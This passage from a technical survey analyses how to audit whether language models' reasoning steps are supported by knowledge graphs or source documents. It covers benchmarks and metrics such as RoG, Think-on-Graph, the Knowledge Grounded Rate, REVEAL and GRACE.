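Every model answered more questions correctly than it supported with a valid path. Nguyen and colleagues report that this gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may be able to give the answer without needing to reason. The gap doesn't grow with size in the CWQ results, where Vicuna has the largest gap and ChatGPT's is smaller than either Qwen model's.

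The gap tends to grow with model size on GrailQA, but all the reasoning scores there are close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the answer score. ChatGPT has the highest ratio of reasoning score to answer score on both sets, at 74% on CWQ and 18% on GrailQA. The models also come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The two Qwen models, the only pair from one family, have nearly equal gaps on CWQ, but the bigger model has a larger gap on GrailQA.

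The GrailQA reasoning scores are low enough to raise doubts about the matching. ChatGPT's answer score fell by about half from CWQ to GrailQA, while its reasoning score fell by nearly 90%. Nguyen and colleagues describe GrailQA as the more complex set, and the models may well have reasoned worse on it. But a natural sentence about a specialised relation may look little like the relation's label in Freebase, so a true step could fall below the matching threshold. Reading a sample of the GrailQA responses would show how much this affects the scores.

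Factual errors were the most common failure on both sets, and coherence errors made up a larger share on GrailQA than on CWQ. The counting method affects this breakdown. The program tests for coherence only if every step has passed the factual test, so a chain with a false triple and a broken order counts only as a factual error. The program also counts true steps without a good match, like the one about Keller, as factual errors.

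Adding the correct sequence of relations to each worked example as a hint raised the CWQ reasoning score by 1.47 points for ChatGPT and 4.32 for Vicuna. Self-consistency, which normally means sampling several responses and taking the most common answer, also raised scores. Nguyen and colleagues reported a maximum over four samples of 40.73 for ChatGPT, up from 37.13, but it isn't clear what they took the maximum of. If it was the best response to each question, and each of the four had an independent 36% chance of being faithful, about 83% of questions would have had at least one faithful response. The small rise suggests either that the four responses were usually alike or that the figure is the best of four complete runs. Either way, taking the maximum favours self-consistency in the comparison.

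### Comparing the program with human annotators

To test the program, Nguyen and colleagues had two PhD students judge 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. The annotators agreed with 95.42% of the program's "faithful" classifications, but the program classified as faithful only 83.88% of the responses that the annotators considered faithful. For unfaithful responses, its precision was 86.12% and its recall 96.01%. These figures imply that the annotators classified about 50 of the 100 responses as faithful and the program about 44, so on this sample the program slightly underestimates how often the model's responses are faithful.

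This is good agreement, but the annotators compared the steps with the reference paths and did not check whether they were true. They were told to mark a response as incorrect if a step used an entity or relation that was not in those paths, so a true step on another route would fail with both the annotators and the program. The check also gave only one verdict per response. A program can reject the right responses while blaming the wrong steps, so an auditor who wants a ratio of supported steps would need a separate check of individual triples. The sample contained no GrailQA questions, so it can't show whether the scores of 1% to 4% are real.

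### Newer models writing paths from memory

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) intended mainly to measure creativity, provides figures for much more recent models. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many paths as possible between an entity and a target. One asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One possible path is that Vettel drove for Scuderia Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who has been Piquet's partner.

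Wadhwa and colleagues call a path structurally valid if its triples connect, and factual if every triple is true. They discard structurally invalid paths before scoring, so the results don't show how often models write such paths. In one published example, Claude Haiku 4.5 goes from Penguin Random House to "Distinguished Editors" and then starts again from Salman Rushdie, which breaks the chain.

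The table compares the average number of structurally valid paths per question with the number that are fully factual. The last column is the second number divided by the first.

| Model | Structurally valid paths | Fully factual paths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.17 | 22.62 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 28.52 | 17.79 | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 24.07 | 15.34 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.43 | 11.52 | 56% |
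| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.10 | 5.85 | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 12.11 | 5.79 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 11.39 | 6.39 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.89 | 2.18 | 32% |

GPT-5.5 wrote the most factual paths, but it also wrote almost 18 paths per question with at least one triple marked false. Claude Opus 4.7's paths averaged about three triples, and 77% of its triples were factual. If errors were independent, about 46% of paths that long would be fully factual. The actual share was 56%, which suggests that errors tend to occur in the same paths.

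These shares probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because the prompt encourages guessing by asking for as many paths as possible and for little-known connections. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar to a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the summary of its reasoning expressed uncertainty about who belonged to the academy, but its answer listed two directors of the film *Airplane!* as members without any caveat.

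Asking for many paths also produces repetition. GPT-5 wrote 19 paths for the same question. Thirteen began with the triple stating that Abdul-Jabbar studied at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other six began with his Presidential Medal of Freedom. A ratio that included every occurrence of a triple would count the fact about his university 13 times.

A more basic difference from the audit by Nguyen and colleagues is that Wadhwa and colleagues used the knowledge graph Wikidata to write the questions, but not to check the answers. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged each triple from its own memory. It was told to accept a relationship that is plausible and could reasonably have occurred, "even if not directly verifiable". Strictly speaking, the results therefore measure whether another model rates the triples as plausible, not whether an external source supports them. The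 advantage is that a true triple does not fail merely because a graph lacks it.

Despite these lenient instructions, the judge was often too strict. One of the researchers labelled 346 triples using web searches and found 274 correct and 72 incorrect. The judge caught 94% of the incorrect triples but accepted only 77% of the correct ones, and nearly half of the triples it rejected were correct. Many of its mistakes involved obscure people. For example, it rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann on the grounds that there was no record of a musician called Rick McPhail.

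These errors greatly lower the score for whole paths. If the judge accepts each true triple with a probability of 77%, a path of three true triples has only a 46% chance of passing. However, the error rate clearly varies between models. The judge accepted 86% of GPT-5's triples, which would be almost impossible if it wrongly rejected 23% of the true ones. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the shares, since it stayed the same when Wadhwa and colleagues rescored six model configurations with two other judges.

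In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) asked GPT-4o to write out how a drug acts on a disease, as a chain or network of interactions between proteins, biological processes and other entities. They compared its output with DrugMechDB, a curated graph of the mechanisms for 4,664 pairs of drugs and diseases. They tested the model on 1,000 of these pairs, and on another 1,000 pairs for which it should have found no mechanism.

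When the prompt named the disease, GPT-4o gave a mechanism for 85% of the real drug-disease pairs and correctly gave none for 98% of the others. But only 37% of the entities between the drug and the disease matched the reference. By a looser test, 90% of the connections between matching entities were consistent with the reference. If one entity led to another in GPT-4o's version, it had to do so in the reference too, but either version could include extra steps in between.

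An auditor could therefore report 37% or 90% for the same output. The 37% figure understates support because medical texts describe the same mechanism in different ways, and some omit or combine intermediate steps. When the prompt mentioned the entities directly associated with the disease, the match on the remaining entities rose to 51%. Mohan and Karaletsos think this is because the extra information indicated which version of the mechanism they wanted. The 90% figure overstates support because it ignores every entity without a match, including any that the model invented. For a more accurate estimate, a pharmacologist would need to separate the alternative descriptions from the mistakes among the unmatched entities.

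Other researchers avoid the matching problem by asking about each hop separately. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divided 967 four-hop questions into multiple-choice sub-questions and supplied the answers to the earlier ones. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 93.80%, 95.66% and 92.66% of the first three sub-questions right, and 79.63% of the fourth. These percentages measure how often a model can answer a hop when the question has already been divided into steps, but not how often it would write that hop correctly in its own chain of reasoning.

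On questions where models answered all four sub-questions correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right, on average, without writing out any reasoning. Writing the reasoning first raised this by 21.9 points, to about 82%, so models still failed some questions even when they knew every fact on the path.

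## Auditing systems that build their reasoning from a knowledge graph

When a model answers from memory, its wording may differ from the graph's, so Nguyen and colleagues needed a similarity search to match its sentences to triples. Other systems give the model access to the graph while it reasons. Their steps use the graph's entities and relation labels, so an auditor can look them up. But the model still writes part of the output itself, which a count of valid triples may not cover.

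### Planning a path and walking the graph

*Reasoning on Graphs*, usually shortened to RoG, is a system in which the model proposes a sequence of relations and a program then looks it up. As *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) describes it, the system works in three stages. For the question about Justin Bieber's brother, they could go like this:

1. **Planning.** The model, which its developers trained on a knowledge graph, writes a path of relations without entities, such as "child of → father of".
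2. **Retrieval.** A program starts at Justin Bieber and follows these relations through the graph. It finds a path to each of Jeremy Bieber's children, including Jaxon, Jazmyn and Justin himself.
3. **Reasoning.** The model reads the retrieved paths and writes an answer.

The retrieval stage takes its triples from the graph, so they are always in it. The model writes the plan and the answer, so either can contain errors.

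Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, had the model walk through the graph one hop at a time instead. One of their examples asks about the majority party in the country where Canberra is:

1. The model identifies Canberra as the entity to start from.
2. A program lists every relation linked to Canberra, and the model picks up to three, such as "capital of", "country" and "territory".
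3. The program retrieves the entities at the other end of these relations, and the model again keeps up to three. Here they are Australia and the Australian Capital Territory.
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes the answer. If not, it repeats the search from the new entities.
5. If three hops are not enough, the model answers from memory alone.

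In this example the graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia. The agent finds a triple stating that Anthony Albanese is the prime minister, and the model supplies his party from memory. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model can fill a gap in the graph. But it also means that an auditor cannot check the deciding fact, Albanese's party, against the graph.

### Looking up the triples

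Sui and colleagues write a path as a starting entity s followed by steps (r₁, e₁), …, (rₙ, eₙ), each consisting of a relation and the entity it leads to. The path is valid if:

(eₖ₋₁, rₖ, eₖ) ∈ G for every k from 1 to n, with e₀ = s

This condition tests both whether the path is connected and whether its triples are in the graph. It needs no similarity threshold, so the claim that JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa fails, however closely it resembles the triple that gives his birthplace as Mobile.

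An auditor using exact lookup must still make some decisions, such as how to handle the direction of relations. Sui and colleagues' example of a valid path goes from Justin Bieber through a relation labelled "son" to Jeremy Bieber, and they explain that this makes Jeremy the father. In the usual order of head, relation and tail, the same path would make Jeremy the son. Think-on-Graph follows relations both ways, so a checker that tries only one direction would reject some of its correct steps, while a checker that ignores direction would accept a claim that Jeremy is Justin's son. The safest approach is to store the direction with each step and look up the triple in that direction.

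A relation can also be reversed after the lookup, when triples are converted into sentences. Sun and colleagues tested prompts that do this conversion, and their example turns the correct triple (Canberra, capital of, Australia) into the false sentence "The capital of Canberra is Australia." If users read sentences, the auditor should check a sample of the sentences as well as the triples.

The auditor must also decide what counts as one step. To find the teams of the athlete Nate Robinson in Freebase, Liu and colleagues follow one relation from Robinson to an intermediate entity, apparently a roster entry, and a second relation from there to the team. The fact that he played for a team therefore counts as two steps in the validity ratio. A step that links Robinson directly to the team would fail the lookup unless the auditor treats the two relations as one.

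Lookups should use the graph's identifiers, since names can be ambiguous or missing. Liu and colleagues note that many entities in Freebase have no readable name, only a code. The auditor also has to use the same graph as the system. Sun and colleagues ran Think-on-Graph on both Freebase and Wikidata, and a path from one would usually fail a lookup in the other because the two use different identifiers and relations.

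RoG's plans need a different version of the test, because they contain no entities after the starting point. A plan r₁, …, rₙ can at most be executable:

There are entities e₁, …, eₙ such that (eₖ₋₁, rₖ, eₖ) ∈ G for every k, with e₀ = s

This condition is weaker because the plan "child of → father of" meets it whether the model then answers Jaxon, Jazmyn or Justin.

### The finding that 67% of RoG's steps are valid

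Sui and colleagues audited RoG on WebQSP, a set of questions over Freebase. By their count, 65% of the questions need one hop and the rest need two. They found that 67% of the steps RoG generated were valid and the other 33% either had a format error or did not exist in the graph.

The 33% is only an upper limit on the hallucination rate, because it includes format errors as well as missing facts, and the paper does not report how many failures were of each kind. If half were format errors, 80% of the readable steps would be valid (67 out of 83.5). If nearly all were format errors, almost every readable step would be valid.

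A readable step that fails the lookup may still be true. Freebase has gaps, and Sui and colleagues searched only the triples within a certain number of hops of the entities in the questions. A step that led outside that range could count as absent even though Freebase contains it.

The text also gives no sample size and does not identify the trained version of RoG. If the audit covered 100 steps, the true figure could be between about 58% and 76%, allowing for random sampling error alone. If it covered one path for each of the roughly 1,600 test questions, the range would be about 65% to 69%, or a little wider because errors in the same path tend to occur together.

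A bigger uncertainty is which part of RoG's output the 67% describes. The figure can't describe the retrieved paths, because a program copied those from the graph. Sui and colleagues say they analysed the generation of whole reasoning paths and that the steps offer few guarantees of "feasibility". This suggests they checked the plans, but their definition of a step includes an entity, and RoG's plans don't contain entities.

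One of their examples asks for the form of government of the country that uses the Iranian rial and was established in 1979. The output they print for RoG is a series of relation labels, starting with the one that links a country to its form of government, followed by the answer "Islamic republic". That relation exists in Freebase, so a checker that only looks for the label would accept it. But a checker that tries to execute the plan from the rial would reject the first step, because a currency has no form of government. The plan would first have to go from the rial to Iran.

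If the audit did cover plans, the 33% is not the share of false statements that users read, because the program retrieves nothing for a plan that does not exist in the graph. The user may get an answer with less support, but no invented triple reaches the final stage as evidence. If the audit instead covered explanations that the model wrote after retrieval, the 33% would be more worrying, since users would read those steps as facts from the graph.

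RoG's answers were correct more often than its steps were valid. When Sui and colleagues ran it on WebQSP, its top answer was correct for 83.15% of questions. Suppose RoG wrote one path per question, with exactly as many hops as the question needs. With 67% of the steps valid, between 56% and 78% of the paths would be fully valid, depending on how the invalid steps were distributed. At least 5% of the questions would then have a correct answer without a valid path. This estimate is rough because RoG can propose several plans for one question, and one good plan may be enough.

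### Think-on-Graph's valid paths and unsupported answers

Think-on-Graph copies its triples from the graph, so all of them pass an exact lookup unless the program has a bug. A validity ratio of 100% therefore results from the design and is little evidence of the quality of the answers.

On the question about the rial, Sui and colleagues show Think-on-Graph finding this path:

Iranian rial → countries used → Iran → form of government → Islamic republic → countries → Iran

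All three triples are in the graph and they connect, so the path is valid. But it goes one hop too far, and the system answers "Iran" to a question about a form of government. The last triple also repeats the second one in the opposite direction.

Extra hops seem to be common. On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph's paths averaged a depth of 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the reference paths, and on CWQ the figures were 4.1 and 3.2. These depths probably include the starting entity, since no question in WebQSP needs more than two hops. Every extra hop comes from the graph, so it adds a valid step and can raise a pooled ratio without making any answer better supported.

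A valid path can also be out of date. Sun and colleagues asked for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system answered "Bright House Field", a former name that was still in the graph, so the answer was supported but false. The path is still useful because a reader can follow it back to the outdated triple and correct the graph, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory.

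The lookup is least informative when the system falls back on memory. Liu and colleagues describe a question about which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph called the model 32 times without reaching the team, then answered "University of Washington" from memory. The answer key has "Washington Huskies football", so the answer counts as wrong. An auditor who looked up every triple the system retrieved would find them all valid, although none was the basis for the answer. For this kind of system, the auditor also needs to record where each answer came from.

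### How often the answer comes from the graph

The Knowledge Grounded Rate directly measures how often reasoning steps are supported by an external source, using weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Liu and colleagues devised both the metric and a system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations, which they compared with two others.

Their system chooses only the relations and finds the entities between them when it queries the graph. For the fight song question, it built a chain from Robinson to his teams, which gave eight candidates. It then built a second chain for the condition in the question and kept the only team with that fight song. If the second chain fails, the model filters the candidates from memory, which gets a weight of 0.5. If the first chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory, which gets a weight of 0.

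The other two systems are Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph. Plan-on-Graph is an agent that plans its route through the graph in advance and corrects it along the way. It differs from Paths-over-Graph, which Tan and colleagues evaluated by the overlap of relations with a reference path. Researchers abbreviate both names to PoG, so their results are easy to confuse.

The table gives results on CWQ, where every system uses GPT-4.1-mini. The last two columns are derived from the metric's definition and do not appear in the paper. If s, m and p are the shares of answers that came entirely, partly and not at all from the graph, then s + m/2 equals the Knowledge Grounded Rate and s + m + p equals 1. These two equations allow a range of values for s and p.

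| System | Knowledge Grounded Rate | Answer F1 | Answers entirely from the graph | Answers entirely from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without the graph | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Think-on-Graph | 30.3 | 41.2 | 0–30% | 39–70% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 37.1 | 42.2 | 0–37% | 26–63% |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 69.1 | 57.8 | 38–69% | 0–31% |

By this classification, at least 39% of Think-on-Graph's answers came from the model's memory alone. Its F1 score was only six points higher than that of the same model without a graph. It did better on WebQSP, where most questions need one hop, with a rate of 56.5, compared with 63.3 for Plan-on-Graph and 90.4 for Compositional Chain-of-Relations.

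Liu and colleagues designed both the metric and the winning system, so the result may depend on their choices. The weight of 0.5 for partial grounding is arbitrary, but it hardly affects the ranking. If partly grounded answers scored zero, Compositional Chain-of-Relations would score at least 38, Plan-on-Graph at most 37 and Think-on-Graph at most 30. Compositional Chain-of-Relations would beat Think-on-Graph at any weight between 0 and 1, and could fall behind Plan-on-Graph only at a weight above about 0.93.

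The classification of the answers matters more. For Compositional Chain-of-Relations, it follows automatically from whether the system used a fallback. Think-on-Graph has no equivalent record of partial grounding, because the model always writes the answer after reading the retrieved paths. Liu and colleagues say that they applied the same criteria to every system, but someone still had to decide whether the model had copied each answer from a path or added knowledge of its own. Think-on-Graph's rate of 56.5 on WebQSP is possible only if at least 13% of its answers received the full weight. A stricter judge who gave none of them the full weight would have scored it at most 50, while a more lenient one could have scored it above 56.5.

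The metric also gives a higher score for exactly what the new system adds. When Liu and colleagues removed the second chain and had the model apply the conditions from memory, the Knowledge Grounded Rate on CWQ fell from 69.1 to 49.8, but F1 fell only from 57.8 to 52.0. The rate would fall by that 19.3 points if about 39% of the answers moved from full to half weight. These answers do lose support, since nobody can check the model's filtering against the graph. But the rate would fall even if the model filtered every candidate correctly, so the drop doesn't measure how many errors the second chain prevents.

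Liu and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and accuracy improve together. That is true when comparing the systems in the table, but not when comparing sets of questions. They also tested the systems on 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, such as the fight song:

| System | Rate, all of CWQ | Rate, questions with conditions | F1, all of CWQ | F1, questions with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
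| Think-on-Graph | 30.3 | 24.2 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 37.1 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 69.1 | 61.9 | 57.8 | 62.3 |

All three systems answered these questions more accurately than CWQ as a whole, but had lower Knowledge Grounded Rates on them. A condition may give the model another clue for answering from memory, while making the answer harder to find by searching the graph.

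Changing the model had little effect on the two older systems. With DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4.1-mini, Think-on-Graph scored 28.6 on CWQ and Plan-on-Graph 35.8, while Compositional Chain-of-Relations rose to 74.2. On the questions with conditions, Compositional Chain-of-Relations rose from 61.9 to 77.3 with GPT-5.4-mini. Liu and colleagues did not run the other systems with that model, so the results don't show whether newer models narrow the gap between the systems.

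### Comparing figures from different audits

The 67% for RoG and the 69.1 for Compositional Chain-of-Relations measure different things. RoG's figure is a share of steps on WebQSP, and an invalid step lowers it even if the answer is correct. The figure for Compositional Chain-of-Relations is a weighted share of answers on CWQ, where an answer from a badly chosen relation can still get full weight. Liu and colleagues report RoG's accuracy but not its Knowledge Grounded Rate, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems by support.

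The two kinds of measurement can give very different results for the same system. The triples in Think-on-Graph's paths are 100% valid by design, but its Knowledge Grounded Rate on CWQ is 30.3. It is a mistake to compare either figure with RoG's 67%. Using the 100% would suggest that walking the graph solves the problem of unsupported reasoning, while using the 30.3 would suggest the opposite.

Like the 69.1, the 48.1% that Luo and colleagues found when they removed the restriction to paths in the graph comes from CWQ. But it covers only correct answers, and it counts a path in the graph as a success even if the model recalled it from memory.

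Comparisons within Liu and colleagues' results are much safer, because the systems used the same questions, the same model and the same copy of Freebase. The CWQ test set has about 3,500 questions, so random error in each rate is less than two points, far smaller than the gaps between Compositional Chain-of-Relations and the other two. It isn't safe to compare these rates with those from other versions of the metric, because the scoring can differ. In the earlier conference paper on their system, Liu and colleagues marked each answer yes or no, with no category for partial grounding.

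Settings can also matter as much as system design. Compositional Chain-of-Relations scored 50.3 on CWQ when Liu and colleagues limited it to two hops, 63.0 with three and 69.1 with four. Two hops are too few for 16% of the questions, and a system that runs out of hops has to answer from memory. The comparison on CWQ allowed up to four hops, whereas Sun and colleagues used three in their own experiments with Think-on-Graph. Another audit using their setting could therefore produce a different rate, even with the same code, model and questions.

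## Checking steps against supplied documents

Documents contain sentences instead of triples, so an auditor can't look up a step directly. A checker has to read the passages and judge whether they support the step. In large audits the checker is nearly always a language model, which decides many borderline cases based on its written instructions.

### Supported, contradicted or not in the text

Checking a step against a passage resembles natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The passage is the premise and the step is the hypothesis. Suppose the step is that JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa. A passage that gives his birthplace as Mobile contradicts the step, while one that covers only his football career neither entails nor contradicts it.

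Steps that the text contradicts and steps that are missing from it are both unsupported, but they are worth recording separately. A contradicted step is false if the source is right, while a missing one may well be true. Because language models can confuse the two, *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's memory into an encyclopedia, tells its checker to choose "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding year. Without this rule, a naive judge would count claims the evidence doesn't mention as refuted and report too many false claims.

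Some steps are only partly supported. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for adults over 60. A claim that it recommends the drug for all adults overstates the guideline, while a claim that the drug also prevents strokes adds information that isn't in it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether quotations support clinical claims, and its judge must distinguish these two faults. The judge must also mark a claim as contradicted if the quotation contradicts any part of it, and give the less favourable verdict when the choice between two is unclear.

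Other checkers give only a binary score. In *FaithRL* (2026), a method for training models to reason faithfully, the checker outputs 1 if a segment contains meaningful reasoning that the evidence strictly supports, and 0 otherwise. Neutral steps presumably get 0, so an auditor using this checker's instructions should remove those steps before scoring.

The checker's verdict can also depend on what it reads besides the claim and the cited passage. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) shows its checker only those two, to keep the earlier reasoning from biasing the verdict. But any step that depends on earlier ones must first be rewritten to stand alone.

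### Conclusions that combine passages

Suppose one passage names Jeremy Bieber as Justin's father and another names him as Jaxon's. The step "Justin and Jaxon have the same father" follows from the two passages together, but not from either alone.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026), a system for auditing AI agents, tests each cited passage separately, so at least one passage must support the claim by itself. The test compares only the sets of words in the claim and the passage, so it can't distinguish "Jeremy is the father of Justin" from "Justin is the father of Jeremy".

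In GRACE, the benchmark of human-labelled steps by Pham and colleagues, the checker reads all the documents together and accepts valid deductions from them. This rule is better for reasoning chains than testing passages one at a time, which would count as failures many of the steps that combine facts to answer multi-hop questions.

An auditor can also check each deduction separately. *VeryTrace* (2026) gives a model the premises, the rule and the conclusion, and asks only whether the conclusion follows. This is easier than judging whether a long set of documents supports the step. But a valid deduction from a false premise would pass, so the auditor must also check the premises against the documents.

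### REVEAL: separating facts from logic

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, an earlier dataset that labels factual and logical correctness separately. In one example, a model gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so its logic counts as correct.

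REVEAL covers 1,002 answers to 704 questions, written without source documents by three long-outdated models. Jacovi and colleagues retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs for each factual step. Five annotators judged whether a paragraph fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or did not support the step.

Wikipedia fully supported 43.8% of the factual steps, and 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. At least one factual step lacked full support in 77.3% of the chains, and 18.5% of the chains contained a logical error.

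Steps outside the 43.8% can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the steps labelled unsupported and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the paragraphs were relevant, but confirming the step took further reasoning or outside knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another seven, the paragraphs were irrelevant, in one case because the search didn't identify which "Brown" the step meant. The remaining true step made two claims, and the evidence supported only one.

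Jacovi and colleagues estimate that imperfect retrieval caused roughly half of the "unsupported" verdicts. Their breakdown suggests a smaller share, since the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant for only seven of the 40 steps. The bigger problem was how much background knowledge the annotators could use.

Unsupported steps made up 38.6% of all factual steps. If about half of them were true, as in the sample, then about 20% of factual steps were true but unsupported, and at least 64% were true overall. These are rough estimates from a small sample. One of the four question sets also requires estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which Wikipedia rarely covers.

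The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for factual steps was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of answers that contained a step without a clear majority label, so the percentages above exclude the most ambiguous answers.

### How GRACE was built

In REVEAL, the model answered first and the researchers looked for evidence afterwards, so a step could seem unsupported because their search missed the evidence. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the documents before it answered.

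Pham and colleagues used four sets of questions. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA contain multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages. ReClor's logic questions come from graduate admission tests, and LogiQA's come from Chinese civil service exams. Many of the exam questions are about something outside the passage, such as which new fact would weaken an argument. Pham and colleagues dropped 65% of the ReClor questions and 52% of the LogiQA questions, mostly with an automatic filter that removed questions of this kind.

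Ten models answered the remaining 15,706 questions, producing 160,000 reasoning chains with more than 640,000 steps. Eight had publicly available weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt prohibited outside information and required numbered steps with citations, so the findings may not apply to free-form thinking traces.

Pham and colleagues derived their error categories from the models' mistakes:

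1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, reviewed a sample of chains and described each error in its own words. It flagged more than 30,000 steps.
2. A program converted the descriptions into vectors and grouped similar ones, which produced 138 clusters covering 86% of the flagged steps.
3. The researchers merged clusters that described the same kind of mistake, ending with eight categories.

Nearly all errors on the exam questions initially fell into one cluster of logical fallacies. To divide it, Pham and colleagues repeated the process with a prompt focused on the logical structure of each error. The four exam categories therefore depend more on the choice of prompt than the four multi-hop categories do.

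| Questions | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Groundedness violation | No passage states where the director Mario Bava died, but the step infers Rome from a mention of an embassy there |
| Multi-hop | Contradiction | The passage states that the French won the Battle of Borodino, but the step names the Russians |
| Multi-hop | Confusion | The step applies a Dutch term for a type of college to Finland, which has its own term in the passage |
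| Multi-hop | Evidence neglect | The step claims that the references don't mention when the Circus Maximus was built, but they do |
| Exam | Reversed reasoning | The passage requires a group to be united, but the step makes the inability to unite the requirement |
| Exam | Wrong argument reading | The passage describes an alliance against Napoleon, but the step makes him a member |
| Exam | Rule violation | The passage rules out Canada for Berto, but the step sends him there |
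| Exam | Overreaching claim | The passage has "almost all" advances, but the step has "every" advance |

When Pham and colleagues repeated the discovery process with a Gemma 4 model, they arrived at the same eight categories. However, people did the final merging, and the first set of categories may have influenced them. The proportions were less stable, since reversed reasoning made up 13.3% of exam errors when they sorted Gemma's descriptions into the original clusters, compared with 25.7% for Qwen's.

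Three language models then labelled all the chains using these categories. All three agreed on whether a step was supported for 79.2% of steps. Pham and colleagues drew a training set from chains with high agreement and a test set from chains where the models disagreed. Two pairs of annotators labelled the 437 test chains, which contain 2,044 steps, and a fifth person resolved their disagreements. Before the disagreements were resolved, Cohen's kappa within the pairs was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 for the type of error. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

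### What the GRACE rates measure

In the test set, 44.0% of steps were unsupported for MuSiQue, 49.0% for 2WikiMHQA, 29.4% for LogiQA and 30.8% for ReClor. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors on multi-hop questions. Overreaching claims and misreadings of the argument each made up 34.4% of the errors on exam questions.

Of the chains with an unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The share was similar for multi-hop questions (51.6%) and exam questions (47.3%).

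In two published cases, the model's reasoning contained a step that fails the audit but didn't mislead a reader about the answer. In one, the model had to find the main airport of the city where a football team is based. It wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the passages, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. In the other, the model misread a principle about fraud in its first step, then corrected itself in the second.

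These percentages don't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the test includes only chains on which the automatic judges disagreed. This leaves out many chains whose steps are all clearly supported and some whose errors are obvious. The selection may have affected the question sets differently, so the gap between multi-hop and exam questions is also uncertain.

Pham and colleagues don't report a rate for the full pool of 160,000 chains. The 79.2% agreement is how often the judges gave the same verdict, whether or not that verdict was "unsupported". The training set can't provide a rate either, because they built it so that half of its chains contain an error. However, they also released the unfiltered training data, so an auditor could calculate a rate from the automatic labels.

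The closest published figures come from a separate experiment that trained models to write better-supported steps. Before this training, automatic judges found 32% of steps unsupported for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 22% for one with 8 billion. In the test set, the five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 43.7%. This suggests that the test set roughly doubles the rate for models of this size, but the comparison is loose because people labelled the steps in the test set, while language models labelled those in the experiment.

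Differences between individual models are also hard to interpret. The test rate was 16.1% for Gemma-4-31B and 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. A gap this large is probably real, but each model contributed only about 44 chains, all selected because they were hard to judge.

### How well models work as checkers

Pham and colleagues used the human labels to test how well models check steps. In the table, step F1 measures how well a model separates supported from unsupported steps, and category F1 measures how well it identifies the type of error. The last two are versions the researchers trained on GRACE's training set.

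| Checker | Step F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.46 | 72.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.53 | 58.43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.46 | 58.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.70 | 47.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.59 | 54.36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.85 | 41.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.56 | 27.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.76 | 26.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.21 | 61.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 68.57 | 64.76 |

If step F1 measures how well a checker finds unsupported steps, a checker that marked every step as unsupported would score about 55. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than this without training. The best checker scored 81.46. Under the same assumption, and if its precision and recall were equal, it missed nearly one in five unsupported steps, and nearly one in five of its flags was wrong. These error rates are probably lower on ordinary chains, which are easier to judge.

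Every checker was worse at naming the error than at judging whether a step was supported, so a breakdown by error type is less reliable than the overall share of supported steps. The test may also favour the Gemini and GPT models, because disagreements among three other judges, two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model, determined the test set. At least one of those three was wrong whenever they disagreed about whether a step was supported.

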